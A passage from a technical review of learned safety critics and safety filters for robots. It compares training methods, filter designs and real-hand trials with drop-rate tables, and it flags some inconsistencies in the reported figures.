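| λ = 0.5, average of 2 steps | 31.9% | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| λ = 0.99, average of up to 100 steps | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
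| Lowest margin in the whole recording | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

Longer targets made a large difference, though training lasted only 2,000 steps and a one-step critic might catch up given more time. The method in the last row uses no recursion, only the worst margin in each finished recording, and it missed the fewest doomed states in all three tasks.

Chen and colleagues treat that method as an ideal for comparison, because real robots often record only fragments of a run and it can be hard to tell when an episode is over. A simulator can record whole runs, and a script that lets each scene settle can make the end of an episode clearer. Developers may therefore not need recursion to evaluate a fixed policy in simulation. Recursion is still useful for estimating the best rescue, which no single recording contains.

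### Covering the nominal policy's actions

A reachability critic is usually trained on runs of the rescue policy, so it can learn accurate values for rescues and poor ones for everything else. At run time, it has to evaluate the nominal policy, which may, for example, reach right past a glass that the rescue policy never touched in training.

Nakamura and colleagues fixed this by taking half the training runs from the rescue policy and half from a policy that does the task. In a test with a real arm and an open bag of sweets, a filter whose critic had learned only from rescue runs moved erratically and spilled in 20 percent of trials, more often than a filter whose critic had learned from the mixture. The critic learned inside a model of real recordings rather than a physics simulator, but the same gap would appear in simulated data. For the task runs, the training target also uses the task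 policy's next action instead of the best one, so the mixed critic no longer estimates only how well the best rescue would do.

The shape of the margin also affects training. A margin from a classifier of safe and failed images stays nearly constant up to the boundary between the two, then jumps. The safety value has the same shape, so a gentle nudge and a hard shove can get almost the same score until it is too late to choose between them.

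Nakamura and colleagues added a gradient penalty, which penalizes the margin for changing much faster than a set rate between safe and failed examples. On a simulated car, this cut the margin's largest change in a single time step from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. The classifier was as accurate as before and needed no extra labels.

### Pessimistic training

A critic can be badly wrong about actions that are rare in its data. One safeguard is an ensemble, a set of critics that start from different random weights. The critics tend to agree where data are dense and disagree where data are sparse. Suppose five critics estimate the probability that a push leads to failure as 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The average of all five is 0.22, but the average of the two highest is 0.45. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would allow the push if it used the first average and block it if it used the second.

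This again uses conditional value at risk, but applies it to the predictions of the five critics instead of the outcomes in several simulated worlds. It offers little protection against an error that all the simulated worlds share, because all five critics learn that error.

Another approach builds the pessimism into the loss. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a recursive critic with

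$$L=\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-T\big)^2\Big].$$

*Q* is again a failure score, *T* is its one-step recursive target, π is the policy, and *D* is the stored data, which also supplies the states. The last term is ordinary recursive training. The bracket after α raises the failure scores of actions the policy would choose and lowers those of actions already in the data, and α sets the amount of this pessimism.

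If the network can fit each action separately, a single update moves the score to

$$Q(s,a)=T+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{D(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where *D*(*a* | *s*) is the share of action *a* among the stored actions in that state. Suppose α is 0.1 and the data contain 20 percent hard shoves and 80 percent gentle nudges, while the policy now chooses shoves 60 percent of the time. The score for a shove rises by 0.2 and the score for a nudge falls by 0.05. Averaged over the policy's choices, the score rises by 0.1.

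The critic's estimates are therefore cautious on average but not for every action, a limit that *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) also notes. This matters for targeted sampling, because deliberately collecting failures can lower the predicted risk of the actions that cause them. If half the stored actions are violent shoves and the nominal policy chooses one only 1 percent of the time, the same formula lowers the score of a shove by about 0.1. An ensemble is the safer form of pessimism for such data.

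Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks and report up to 50 percent fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods. They also prove an upper limit on the failure probability after each policy update, but the limit can be too loose to help. One of its terms is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ limits how far the policy may change in one update and ε is the largest average effect of the new policy on the failure score in any state. If γ is 0.99 and both δ and ε are 0.01, this term is 14, far above any possible probability. The critic would have to overestimate the effect of the policy's actions by about 0.14 on average to cancel it.

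All these methods sacrifice calibration by design. A developer who wants both a cautious score and a calibrated probability can store the average of the ensemble's most pessimistic predictions alongside the average of all its predictions.

### Distilling a teacher into a student

In teacher-student distillation, the developer trains a teacher critic that receives privileged information, such as the friction under the glass. A student critic then learns to reproduce the teacher's output from inputs the real robot will have, such as camera images, joint readings and the last few seconds of motion. The student can be trained with the same classification loss, using the teacher's probability in place of each 0 or 1 label.

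The student still has to average over worlds that its sensors can't distinguish. If an action fails 40 percent of the time on slippery tables and 20 percent of the time on the rest, and half the tables are slippery, the student's best output is 0.3. A critic trained on the original labels would converge to the same output with enough data.

Distillation mainly reduces the amount of data the student needs. In this example, each label is either 0 or 1, while the teacher's targets are 0.4 or 0.2 and so vary less. With 100 examples, the average of the labels has a standard error of about 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the teacher's targets. This benefit depends on the targets being correct, because the student also learns the teacher's errors, and training on 100 examples reinforces them.

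Distilling a reachability critic can also make the student overestimate safety, because the best rescue may depend on information hidden from the student. Suppose a glass is sliding toward the edge of a table. If the table is grippy, the arm should stop pushing, since reaching across would knock the glass over. If the table is slippery, the arm must reach across and block the glass. A teacher that receives the friction as input rates both situations as safe, because it can pick the right rescue for each, and the student learns to give the same ratings. The real arm has to pick a rescue without that input, so if both kinds of table are equally common, it loses the glass half the time.

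In general, the average of the best results is at least as high as the best average result:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\max_a Q(s,a,\xi)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[Q(s,a,\xi)\big],$$

where ξ is the hidden information. The remedy is to train the rescue policy on the real robot's inputs first. The teacher can then use privileged information to predict how often that particular policy fails, without assuming a rescue that the robot couldn't have chosen.

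### A horizon critic for a walking robot

Ju and colleagues combine several of these ideas, though not distillation. Their simulated robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2 that makes 50 decisions a second. They train the critic and the walking policy together with the safety filter on, so the labels describe the filtered policy. During training, the simulator varies masses, motor properties and contacts, delays commands, adds sensor noise, drops joint signals and pushes the robot.

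The critic outputs a safety score *h*, which a standard S-shaped function turns into the probability of staying upright for the next *H* steps. The loss has four parts:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+0.5\,L_{\text{temp}}+0.0001\,L_{\text{grad}}+0.00001\,L_{\text{weight}}.$$

- $L_{\text{label}}$ is the classification loss for horizon labels. A sample that falls after *n* steps has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, because a distant fall says less about the present state.
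- $L_{\text{temp}}$ discourages implausible changes in the score from one step to the next. On safe steps, the score may lose at most half its distance above a threshold of 0.5.
- $L_{\text{grad}}$ is a gradient penalty, which keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the score.
- $L_{\text{weight}}$ keeps the network's weights small, which discourages needlessly complicated fits.

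Ju and colleagues write that the score should decrease on unsafe steps, but their formula allows a score below the threshold to rise by up to half its distance from the threshold.

The separately stored unsafe samples make up 80 percent of each training batch. The final estimate averages the two most pessimistic of five critics.

Because of these choices, the critic's output is unlikely to match real failure frequencies. If half of a group of similar states lead to a fall after exactly 25 steps, the weighting alone lowers the predicted failure probability from 0.5 to 0.22. The batches instead raise the output. If 1 percent of ordinary states lead to a fall, a raw output of 0.5 corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.0025 under the earlier odds formula. The score may still rank states well, but its threshold needs tuning by trial.

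Ju and colleagues compared a critic that takes only the state as input with one that also takes the action. To judge an action, the state critic needs a prediction of the next state, which the simulator made using its standard physics. When the test physics differed, that prediction could be wrong. In one run, the safety score of the predicted next state fell to about 0.5 while the actual next state still scored close to 1, and the filter made corrections the robot didn't need.

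The state-action critic avoids this by learning from what followed each action in the randomised simulator. It worked better than the state critic when the robot was pushed hard, but the state critic did better under very frequent action noise, which replaced much of the policy's output with random errors. The state-action critic looks like the better choice for a real robot, whose physics never quite match the simulator's.

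Ju and colleagues also compared it with SafeFall, a 2025 fall predictor designed for humanoid robots. They trained their own version of SafeFall for the Go2, labelling only the last 100 milliseconds before a fall as unsafe. They then tested both predictors with strong pushes. In the table, a missed fall is an episode that the predictor marked safe but in which the robot fell. The original results call this a "false positive".

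| Result | Flat, new critic | Flat, SafeFall | Uneven, new critic | Uneven, SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed falls | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |
| Average lead time | 30.0 steps | 12.1 steps | 24.8 steps | 16.8 steps |

On uneven ground, the new critic gave about 0.50 seconds of warning, compared with 0.34 for SafeFall. Part of the difference comes from the labels, since SafeFall learned to recognise only the last five steps. SafeFall also needs less warning, because it triggers a protective fall instead of trying to keep the robot standing. Because the new critic warns more readily, it also raised more than four times as many false alarms as SafeFall.

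The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the error rates. A predictor that misses 8.0 percent of falls and raises false alarms in 7.4 percent of safe episodes must be right at least 92 percent of the time, but the reported accuracy is 61.6 percent. Until someone explains the difference, the lead times are probably the more useful result.

Among horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, 25 steps (0.5 seconds) worked best overall. With one step the filter acted too late, and with 50 it was so cautious that the robot walked worse and sometimes fell more often. However, the published list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, so it isn't certain which value the other experiments used. The average lead of 30 steps on flat ground is longer than either horizon, so some of the alarms must have come from general caution and not from a learned sign of a fall within the horizon.

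With the filter running, the robot stayed up more often than one trained with domain randomisation alone, especially when disturbances were frequent. It also did better under pushes than a robot whose filter used the SafeFall predictor. The critic was trained on flat ground and tested on uneven terrain and under pushes twice as strong, but training and testing both took place in simulation with the same physics engine. Ju and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the critic on data from real robots as a next step.

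## Turning a prediction into an intervention

A critic's prediction prevents a failure only if a safety filter acts on it. At 20 decisions a second, the robot runs this loop:

```
every 50 milliseconds:
    o     = latest sensor readings
    a_nom = nominal_policy(o)
    a     = safety_filter(o, a_nom)
    send a to the motors
```

The filter can switch to a fallback, which requires the critic's threshold to be correct. It can also search for the nearest action the critic accepts, which requires the critic to rank actions correctly. A third option is to add a learned correction, which requires the critic only during training.

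### Switching to a fallback

A switching filter executes

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } \hat p(o,a_{\text{nom}})<\tau\\ a_{\text{fb}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where τ is the threshold and $a_{\text{fb}}$ is the fallback policy's action, such as braking. The critic only has to put each nominal action on the correct side of τ. It can rank two violent shoves in the wrong order without any effect on the robot.

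The fallback also has to work. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback can avoid failure from there and bring the robot to a state where it can remain safe, such as a standstill. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, refusing an action keeps it in one, because the fallback takes over. The robot can then reach an unrecoverable state only if the filter accepts an action it should have refused. This assumes that the fallback behaves on the robot as it did when the developer made the labels.

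A bad threshold can make a switching filter useless. Chen and Nan's master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (2026), tested Recovery RL on a simulated arm that had to move an object past a wall. With a threshold of 0.5, the arm collided in 6 percent of 150 runs but never finished the task. With 0.8, the best threshold they tried, it finished the task in 92 percent of runs but collided in 97 percent.

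### Searching for the nearest acceptable action

A search filter changes the nominal action as little as possible:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}\|a'-a_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(o,a')\ge\beta\,Q(o,a_{\text{fb}}).$$

*Q* is the safety value (higher is safer), and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how early the filter intervenes. Chuang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind that searches along the line between the nominal and fallback actions.

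Suppose the safety value is the lowest tilt margin of the glass, which is 3 degrees for the nominal push and 12 degrees for braking. With β = 0.5, the filter needs a value of at least 6 degrees. If the value rises evenly along the line, the filter moves the action a third of the way toward braking, so the arm slows down instead of stopping. With β = 0.9, it moves the action 87 percent of the way.

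The critic now has to score and correctly rank actions that neither policy would have chosen. Searching also gives the critic more chances to make a mistake. If ten candidate actions are all unsafe and the critic has an independent 5 percent chance of accepting each one, it will accept at least one about 40 percent of the time. A switching filter tests only the nominal action, so its chance of wrongly accepting an action stays at 5 percent.

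### Adding a learned correction

The third kind of filter executes

$$a=\operatorname{clip}\big(a_{\text{nom}}+\delta(o,a_{\text{nom}}),\,-1,\,1\big),$$

where δ is the output of a separately trained policy and the clip keeps each motor command within its limits. Chuang and colleagues trained this policy for their robot hand with a reward at every step until the object fell:

$$r=\frac{1}{1+w\,\|\delta\|^2/n}.$$

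Here *n* is the number of motors, 16 for this hand, and *w* sets how much a correction lowers the reward. A step with no correction gets a reward of 1. A correction of 0.5 on every motor gets 0.89 when *w* is 0.5 and 0.67 when *w* is 2. A drop ends the episode and any further reward, so the policy learns to make corrections that keep the object in the hand. Because *w* is also an input to the policy, an operator can adjust how readily it makes corrections without retraining it.

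A critic helps train this policy by predicting its future reward from privileged information. The critic doesn't run on the robot, so there is no threshold to set, and its errors matter only if they teach the policy bad corrections. In the simulated comparison by Chuang and colleagues, this filter kept more of the task performance than the other two kinds. However, it doesn't give operators a failure probability to record and check.

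### Combining small corrections with takeovers

Chen and Nan combined searching and switching in their own filter. Its critic has one output for collision risk and another for the accumulated cost of coming close to obstacles. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. If the robot isn't moving toward the nearest obstacle, execute the nominal action.
2. If the obstacle is very close and the predicted collision risk is high, let a recovery policy take over.
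3. If the risk is lower but still a concern, or if two copies of the critic disagree, search near the nominal action for a safer one. Execute it only if it reduces the predicted collision risk by a set margin.
4. Otherwise, execute the nominal action.

In the first step, Chen and Nan used a special rule for the arm that checks commanded motion instead of measured motion. An arm pressed against a wall has almost no velocity, so a check on measured motion would let it keep pushing.

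In the wall task, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 94 to 13 percent and raised task success from 90 to 95 percent. With takeovers alone, the arm was in collision for 3.3 percent of time steps. Adding small corrections reduced this to 0.5 percent. It also reduced takeovers per run from 12.6 to 10.8, which suggests that acting early prevented some emergencies.

The filter was less effective in a large maze, where it reduced the share of runs with collisions from 65 percent to 41 percent. All the experiments were simulated and used exact distances to obstacles, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

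### The cost of false alarms

A robot that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour. A critic that wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of safe actions causes about 72 false interventions an hour, or one every 50 seconds. If each one stops the arm for two seconds, the robot loses 4 percent of its working time. If the policy would have failed once in that hour and the critic caught it, only about one intervention in 73 would be justified.

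To limit false alarms to one an hour, the critic can reject only one safe action in 72,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 216,000 independent decisions without a false alarm.

The developer could make the filter wait for two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, this would reduce 72 false alarms an hour to about one every 14 hours. But consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so the same error often lasts for several steps. Waiting also delays the intervention by 50 milliseconds, which in the earlier rollout is long enough for the glass to tip.

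False alarms disrupt the robot's work less when the response is mild. A switching filter stops the robot at each false alarm, while a search filter may only slow it slightly.

### When safe and unsafe situations look the same

Some false alarms occur because the filter can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one. Many filters for camera-equipped robots use the latent state of a world model instead of the image. If the latent state leaves out a glass, a path that hits the glass looks the same as a path through empty space. The filter can then prevent the collision only by blocking both paths.

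Mootz and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity they call overlap. They group recorded examples into cells of similar latent states and actions, then compute the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 400 of 1,000 safe examples share a cell with an unsafe example, the overlap is 40 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe example must refuse at least that share of the safe examples.

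The experiment tested three ways of producing the latent state. A simulated ball had to roll through a maze containing a randomly placed block that was visible only in the camera images. Whenever the filter rejected an action, the ball braked. Each filter's threshold was set to accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions.

| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
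|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without any filter, the ball also reached 72 percent of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37 percent of all runs and the block in 11 percent. With the separate network, these collision rates fell to 6 and 1 percent.

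An overall miss rate can be misleading. The first filter accepted about 2 percent of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15 percent of those that would have hit the block. Its latent state held almost no information about the block, even though the block was visible in the images.

The overlap depends on how finely the examples are sorted. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to 37 percent for the separate network. The actual filters also refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because they could make different decisions within a cell.

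The latent state isn't the only cause of caution. A classifier of the same design that received the exact positions of the ball and block still rejected 25.9 percent of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the separate network. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model, and a separate network can recover only what the sensors record.

### Whether a critic that detects danger can choose a safer action

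A search filter needs a critic that can compare different actions from the same state. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested this with vision-language-action models in simulation. These models are partly random, so running one several times from the same state produces different candidate motions. Bolla generated 16 half-second candidates at each decision. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot moved an uninvolved object more than 5 mm or exerted more than 200 newtons of force.

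Bolla first used the simulator itself to predict what each motion would do. If the nominal motion caused a violation, the filter simulated the other 15 and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all were unsafe, it also tried two short fallback motions that lifted the gripper. With one policy on a set of ten tasks, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 70.5 to 94.0 percent, while task success fell from 88 to 83 percent. Safety improved in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark.

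Bolla then trained six critics on simulator labels for all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. The first AUC below pools candidates from all states, while the second compares candidates only within the same state, using states that had both safe and unsafe candidates.

| Critic | AUC across all states | AUC within one state |
|---|---|---|
| Five critics that receive the candidate motion | 0.778–0.864 | 0.551–0.560 |
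| One critic that receives only the state | 0.864 | 0.5 |

The critic that never received the motion as input detected danger as well as any other critic. For example, suppose half the states are near a glass, where 80 percent of motions are unsafe, and half are far from it, where 10 percent are unsafe. A critic that gives every motion near the glass the same high score, and every other motion the same low score, has an AUC of about 0.85, but it can't help the robot choose between two motions near the glass.

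The critics that did receive the motion were slightly better than chance. When the nominal motion was unsafe and a safe one was available, the best critic picked a safe one 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a random choice. This success rate is too low for a filter that relies on searching for a safe motion.

The training data may be part of the problem. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions, less than 4 percent, included both safe and unsafe candidates. Weighting those decisions more heavily didn't measurably help, but adding more of them improved the ranking slightly. Trying many actions from saved states near the failure boundary would produce more of these decisions. Developers can use them to measure within-state ranking before choosing a search filter.

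A good fallback motion may matter more than ranking candidate motions. Bolla also tested a filter that tried only the two fallback motions when the nominal one was unsafe. Its safety rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one set of tasks and within 3.5 on the other. This filter used the exact simulator to decide whether a fallback was better, so the result doesn't show that a learned critic could do the same.

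### Simulating actions while the robot works

Since the exact simulator chose so much better than the critics, a developer might run a simulator during operation and not train a critic at all. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, propose a way to do this when an object's mass and friction are uncertain:

1. Simulate the whole planned motion once, using the best guess for mass and friction.
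2. At every step, compute how close the grip is to slipping and the motors are to their torque limits, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Select the steps with the highest scores.
4. Simulate only those steps again with many other values of mass and friction, and average the scores according to how likely each value is.
5. Execute the plan if every average is below a limit. Otherwise, use a fallback or make a safe test movement to learn more about the object.

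This approach was tested on a simulated task in which one arm passes a box to another. Over a grid of 48 masses by 48 friction values, the average scores were 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for motor load. The motor load score exceeded the limit of 0.75, so the filter rejected the plan. When the range of masses and friction values was narrowed by hand to imitate a test movement, the scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the filter accepted the plan.

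This method needs no training data, and a developer can add a new kind of failure by writing a formula for it. However, its average can hide a danger, as a critic's can, so a plan may pass even if the box slips in 20 percent of the simulated cases. The repeated steps also start from the state that the best guess predicts. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that a heavier box might have put the arm somewhere else by then.

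Computing time is another limitation. They estimate that 100 parallel simulations, each running at ten times real time, could test 1,000 full motions in the time the robot takes to perform one. On an ordinary desktop computer, they measured a speed of only 1.8 times real time. Bolla's filter needed 5 to 8 seconds on average when the nominal motion was unsafe, but the robot executed only a quarter of a second of motion between decisions.

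The simulator also has to match the real scene closely. When Bolla shifted the simulated objects by a median of 2.35 mm, the simulator still detected unsafe motions well, with an AUC of 0.95. But it chose a safe alternative only 61 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. In another set of tasks, a friction error of 10 percent reduced correct choices to between 64 and 69 percent. Errors of that size are likely on a real table.

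Johansson and colleagues didn't test their method on a real robot or provide a fallback. For now, online simulation seems best suited to well-measured places and to tasks slow enough that the robot can wait for the simulation to finish.

### How interventions confuse the nominal policy

Even a correct intervention can make the task fail. Suppose the nominal policy learned from demonstrations in which the arm always moved straight toward the jar. The filter steers the arm around the glass, into a position that none of the demonstrations covered. The policy may then choose poor actions or keep steering the arm back toward the blocked path.

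In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) address this with InteR-VLA, which trains the policy on more varied demonstrations. They tested it on a real Franka arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. Their filter searched for the nearest action that kept the gripper away from the obstacle. It used a geometric distance estimated from a depth camera, not a learned critic.

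Every policy started with 50 ordinary demonstrations and received 150 more. For the ordinary version, the additional demonstrations followed the direct path. For the "varied paths" version, the operator curved the motion or shifted it left or right, with no obstacle in the way. For the "avoidance" version, an obstacle blocked the path and the operator moved the robot over it or around either side. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

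| Task and policy | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied paths, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision in these tests, but it often stopped the ordinary policies from finishing the task. Counting runs with collisions, the ordinary π0.5 policy closed the drawer in 45 percent of runs without the filter and only 5 percent with it. The filter hindered GR00T N1.5 less, and that policy did slightly better on the sponge task with the filter than without it.

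Since all the versions used the same number of demonstrations, the improvement came from the demonstrations' variety. Even with this variety, the filter was still necessary. Without it, the π0.5 policies avoided collisions in 65 to 80 percent of sponge runs with familiar obstacles, and in only 35 to 50 percent with unfamiliar ones.

A learned critic has a similar problem, because its training data may not include the states that its own interventions create. A geometric distance still works when the arm takes an unusual path, but a critic's prediction may be unreliable there. Developers can reduce this risk by running the filter while they collect simulated data, as Ju and colleagues did for their walking robot.

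## Real-robot trials of safety estimates learned in simulation

Safety components trained in simulation have reduced failures on real robots, in one trial by three quarters. Most researchers tested them by counting failures with and without the component, which shows whether the robot became safer but not whether any prediction was accurate. The largest of these trials could not measure prediction accuracy because its safety filter corrects actions without predicting failure.

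### Early trials

In *CAD2RL* (2016), Sadeghi and Levine trained a network on images of simulated corridors to predict which flight directions would end in a collision. They randomized the textures and lighting and used no real images. A real quadrotor then flew indoors using this network and one camera.

Later projects added a second policy that takes over in danger. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) trained a reachability critic and a backup policy for indoor navigation and tested them on a four-legged robot. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a learned safety value to switch a fast-running four-legged robot to a recovery policy when a collision was likely. *Safe Planner* (2025) applied the idea to task planning. It trained a module in a simulator to predict whether the steps proposed by a large pre-trained model are safe, then used the module on real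 robots.

Predicting whether a robot hand will drop a slippery object is a harder test of transfer than predicting whether a robot will hit a wall, because a drop depends on friction and on small details of each contact. Hitting a wall depends largely on shapes and distances, which a simulator can reproduce well.

### A robot hand and 4,800 goals

Chuang and colleagues ran that harder test with a robot hand that has to move a held object to a requested position and orientation without dropping it. The hand has hard plastic fingertips covered in grip tape and is mounted on an arm that can turn it any way up. They tested it with a real lightbulb and 3D-printed models of a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass. They know of no earlier test of a learned safety filter on a real multi-fingered hand.

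For each object, they trained two task policies in simulation. One receives the object's pose from a motion-capture system, in which eight cameras track small markers on the object. The other receives depth images from a single wrist camera. Each policy has its own safety filter, the learned correction described earlier. The filter receives the same pose or depth images as its policy, along with the direction of gravity, the last half second of joint angles and the policy's proposed action. It doesn't receive the goal, so it can't determine which movements the task needs.

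The simulator randomized fingertip friction between 0.3 and 1.2 and friction on the rest of the hand between 0 and 0.6. The wineglass weighed between 30 and 90 grams. Commands took effect after a delay of 0 to 33 milliseconds, and each joint had a 3 percent chance per step of missing a command. Depth images arrived up to 100 milliseconds late. They had added noise and missing pixels, came from a slightly misplaced camera, and showed random objects floating around the hand.

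Many of these ranges came from measurements. Chuang and colleagues fitted the motor model to about 24 minutes of recordings from one motor. They measured a delay of 12.6 milliseconds for commands and 62.4 for depth images by playing the same motions on the real and simulated hands. Including these delays reduced the typical error between the simulated and real joints from 1.14 degrees to 0.45.

The main trial tested both policies with and without the filter, on all four objects and in six wrist orientations. Each of the 96 combinations had one run of 50 goals, with 10 seconds per goal. For a given object and orientation, each policy, with or without the filter, attempted the same goals in the same order. An object counted as dropped if it was more than 25 cm from the hand for three control steps in a row. A person then put it back, and the run continued with the next goal. The researchers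 had chosen the filter's strength in simulation, so it needed no tuning on the real robot, unlike the penalty in *SPiDR*.

Each row below gives results for the same 300 goals without and with the filter. A goal counts as reached if the object came within 2 cm and about 23 degrees of the target.

| Input and object | Drops, no filter | Drops, filter | Goals reached, no filter | Goals reached, filter |
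|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture, lightbulb | 2 | 0 | 297 | 292 |
| Motion capture, rubber duck | 7 | 2 | 291 | 262 |
| Motion capture, knife | 4 | 1 | 288 | 281 |
| Motion capture, wineglass | 3 | 1 | 266 | 263 |
| Depth camera, lightbulb | 3 | 0 | 284 | 278 |
| Depth camera, rubber duck | 12 | 2 | 264 | 233 |
| Depth camera, knife | 22 | 4 | 163 | 146 |
| Depth camera, wineglass | 51 | 40 | 151 | 143 |

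With motion capture, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 over 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. With the depth camera, drops fell from 88 to 46 and goals reached from 71.8 to 66.7 percent. If drops were independent, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 16 to 4 about once in 85 times. The drops are not fully independent, since each version ran only once per object and orientation, but the number of drops fell in all eight rows.

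The wineglass with the depth camera is the exception to these large reductions. The number of drops decreased only from 51 to 40, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in ten. For the other objects combined, drops with the depth camera decreased from 37 to 6.

With motion capture, the robot reached 44 fewer goals and had 12 fewer drops, or nearly four lost goals for each drop prevented. The rubber duck accounts for 29 of the lost goals. Losses were greater for precise work. The share of goals reached within 1 cm and about 11 degrees fell from 75.6 to 67.2 percent with motion capture, and from 38.3 to 31.8 percent with the depth camera.

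That trade-off may be worthwhile if a drop breaks the object or stops the work. With motion capture, the hand reached an average of 42.9 goals before its first drop in a run of 50, up from 31.8 without the filter. With the depth camera, the average rose from 17.8 to 26.0.

### Where the simulator misjudged the drops

Chuang and colleagues also measured drops in simulation, which allows a rough check on whether simulated failure rates carry over to the real hand. These are the shares of goals that ended in a drop without the filter:

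| Object | Motion capture, simulated | Motion capture, real | Depth camera, simulated | Depth camera, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 6.5% | 0.7% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Rubber duck | 9.1% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Knife | 3.7% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| Wineglass | 6.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 17.0% |

A critic that matched the simulated rates exactly would have predicted too many drops in six of these eight cases and too few in the other two. Its largest error would have been in the most dangerous case, the wineglass with the depth camera, where the real rate was nearly four times the simulated one. Unlike the real tests, the simulated ones used random wrist angles and the full range of randomised physics, and defined a drop as a distance of 30 cm. Those differences may explain why most of the simulated rates are higher, but they can't easily explain the wineglass.

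Vision is the likely cause of that gap. The task policies that used motion capture reached about as many goals on the real hand as in simulation, so the simulated physics seems adequate. The depth policy reached 84 percent of its wineglass goals in simulation but only 50 percent on the real hand. For the knife, its success rate fell from 90 to 54 percent.

To find out why, Chuang and colleagues replayed recorded images from the real camera through the depth policy, which also estimates the object's pose, and compared its estimates with motion capture. For the duck and the lightbulb, the typical errors were within about 1 mm and 1 degree of those in simulation. For the knife, the estimated orientation was more than 45 degrees off in 22 percent of real steps, compared with 5 percent in simulation. For the wineglass, it was that far off in 21 percent of real steps, compared with 0.1 percent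 in simulation, and the median position error grew from 10 to 16.5 mm.

The researchers also blame the visual gap for the filter's poor result on the wineglass. Poor vision probably explains why the glass fell so often, but their other figures suggest that it only partly explains why the filter helped so little. The knife had equally bad orientation errors, yet the filter reduced its drops from 22 to 4. In simulation, the filter lowered the depth policy's drop rate on the wineglass only from 4.4 to 3.5 percent, a reduction of about a fifth, the same as on the real hand.

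### The simulated comparison with critics

The 4,800 goals provide no evidence about a critic's calibration. The deployed filter is a correction policy, and neither it nor the critic that helped train it outputs a failure probability that could be compared with the observed drops.

Chuang and colleagues compared their filter with critic-based ones only in simulation, and only for the rubber duck with the motion-capture policy. They trained a reachability critic and a fallback policy, and used the pair in a switching filter and in a search filter. The critic predicts a distribution of safety values instead of a single number. Both filters average the worst part of that distribution, and averaging over a smaller part makes them more cautious. The search filter also has the setting β described earlier, and a higher β makes it intervene earlier.

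For each setting, 1,024 simulated hands attempted 50 goals each.

| Filter | Setting | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction | *w* = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Search | worst 30%, β = 0.9 | 87.4% | 6.6% |
| Search | worst 30%, β = 0.95 | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Search | worst 30%, β = 0.99 | 28.5% | 1.1% |
| Switching | worst 50% | 90.8% | 9.4% |
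| Switching | worst 10% | 79.3% | 8.2% |
| Switching | worst 5% | 60.6% | 5.7% |

The learned correction halved the drops, and the hand still reached almost as many goals. The search filter came close to the same drop rate only when its success rate fell by about 10 percentage points. The switching filter hardly reduced drops until it was so cautious that the hand missed many of its goals.

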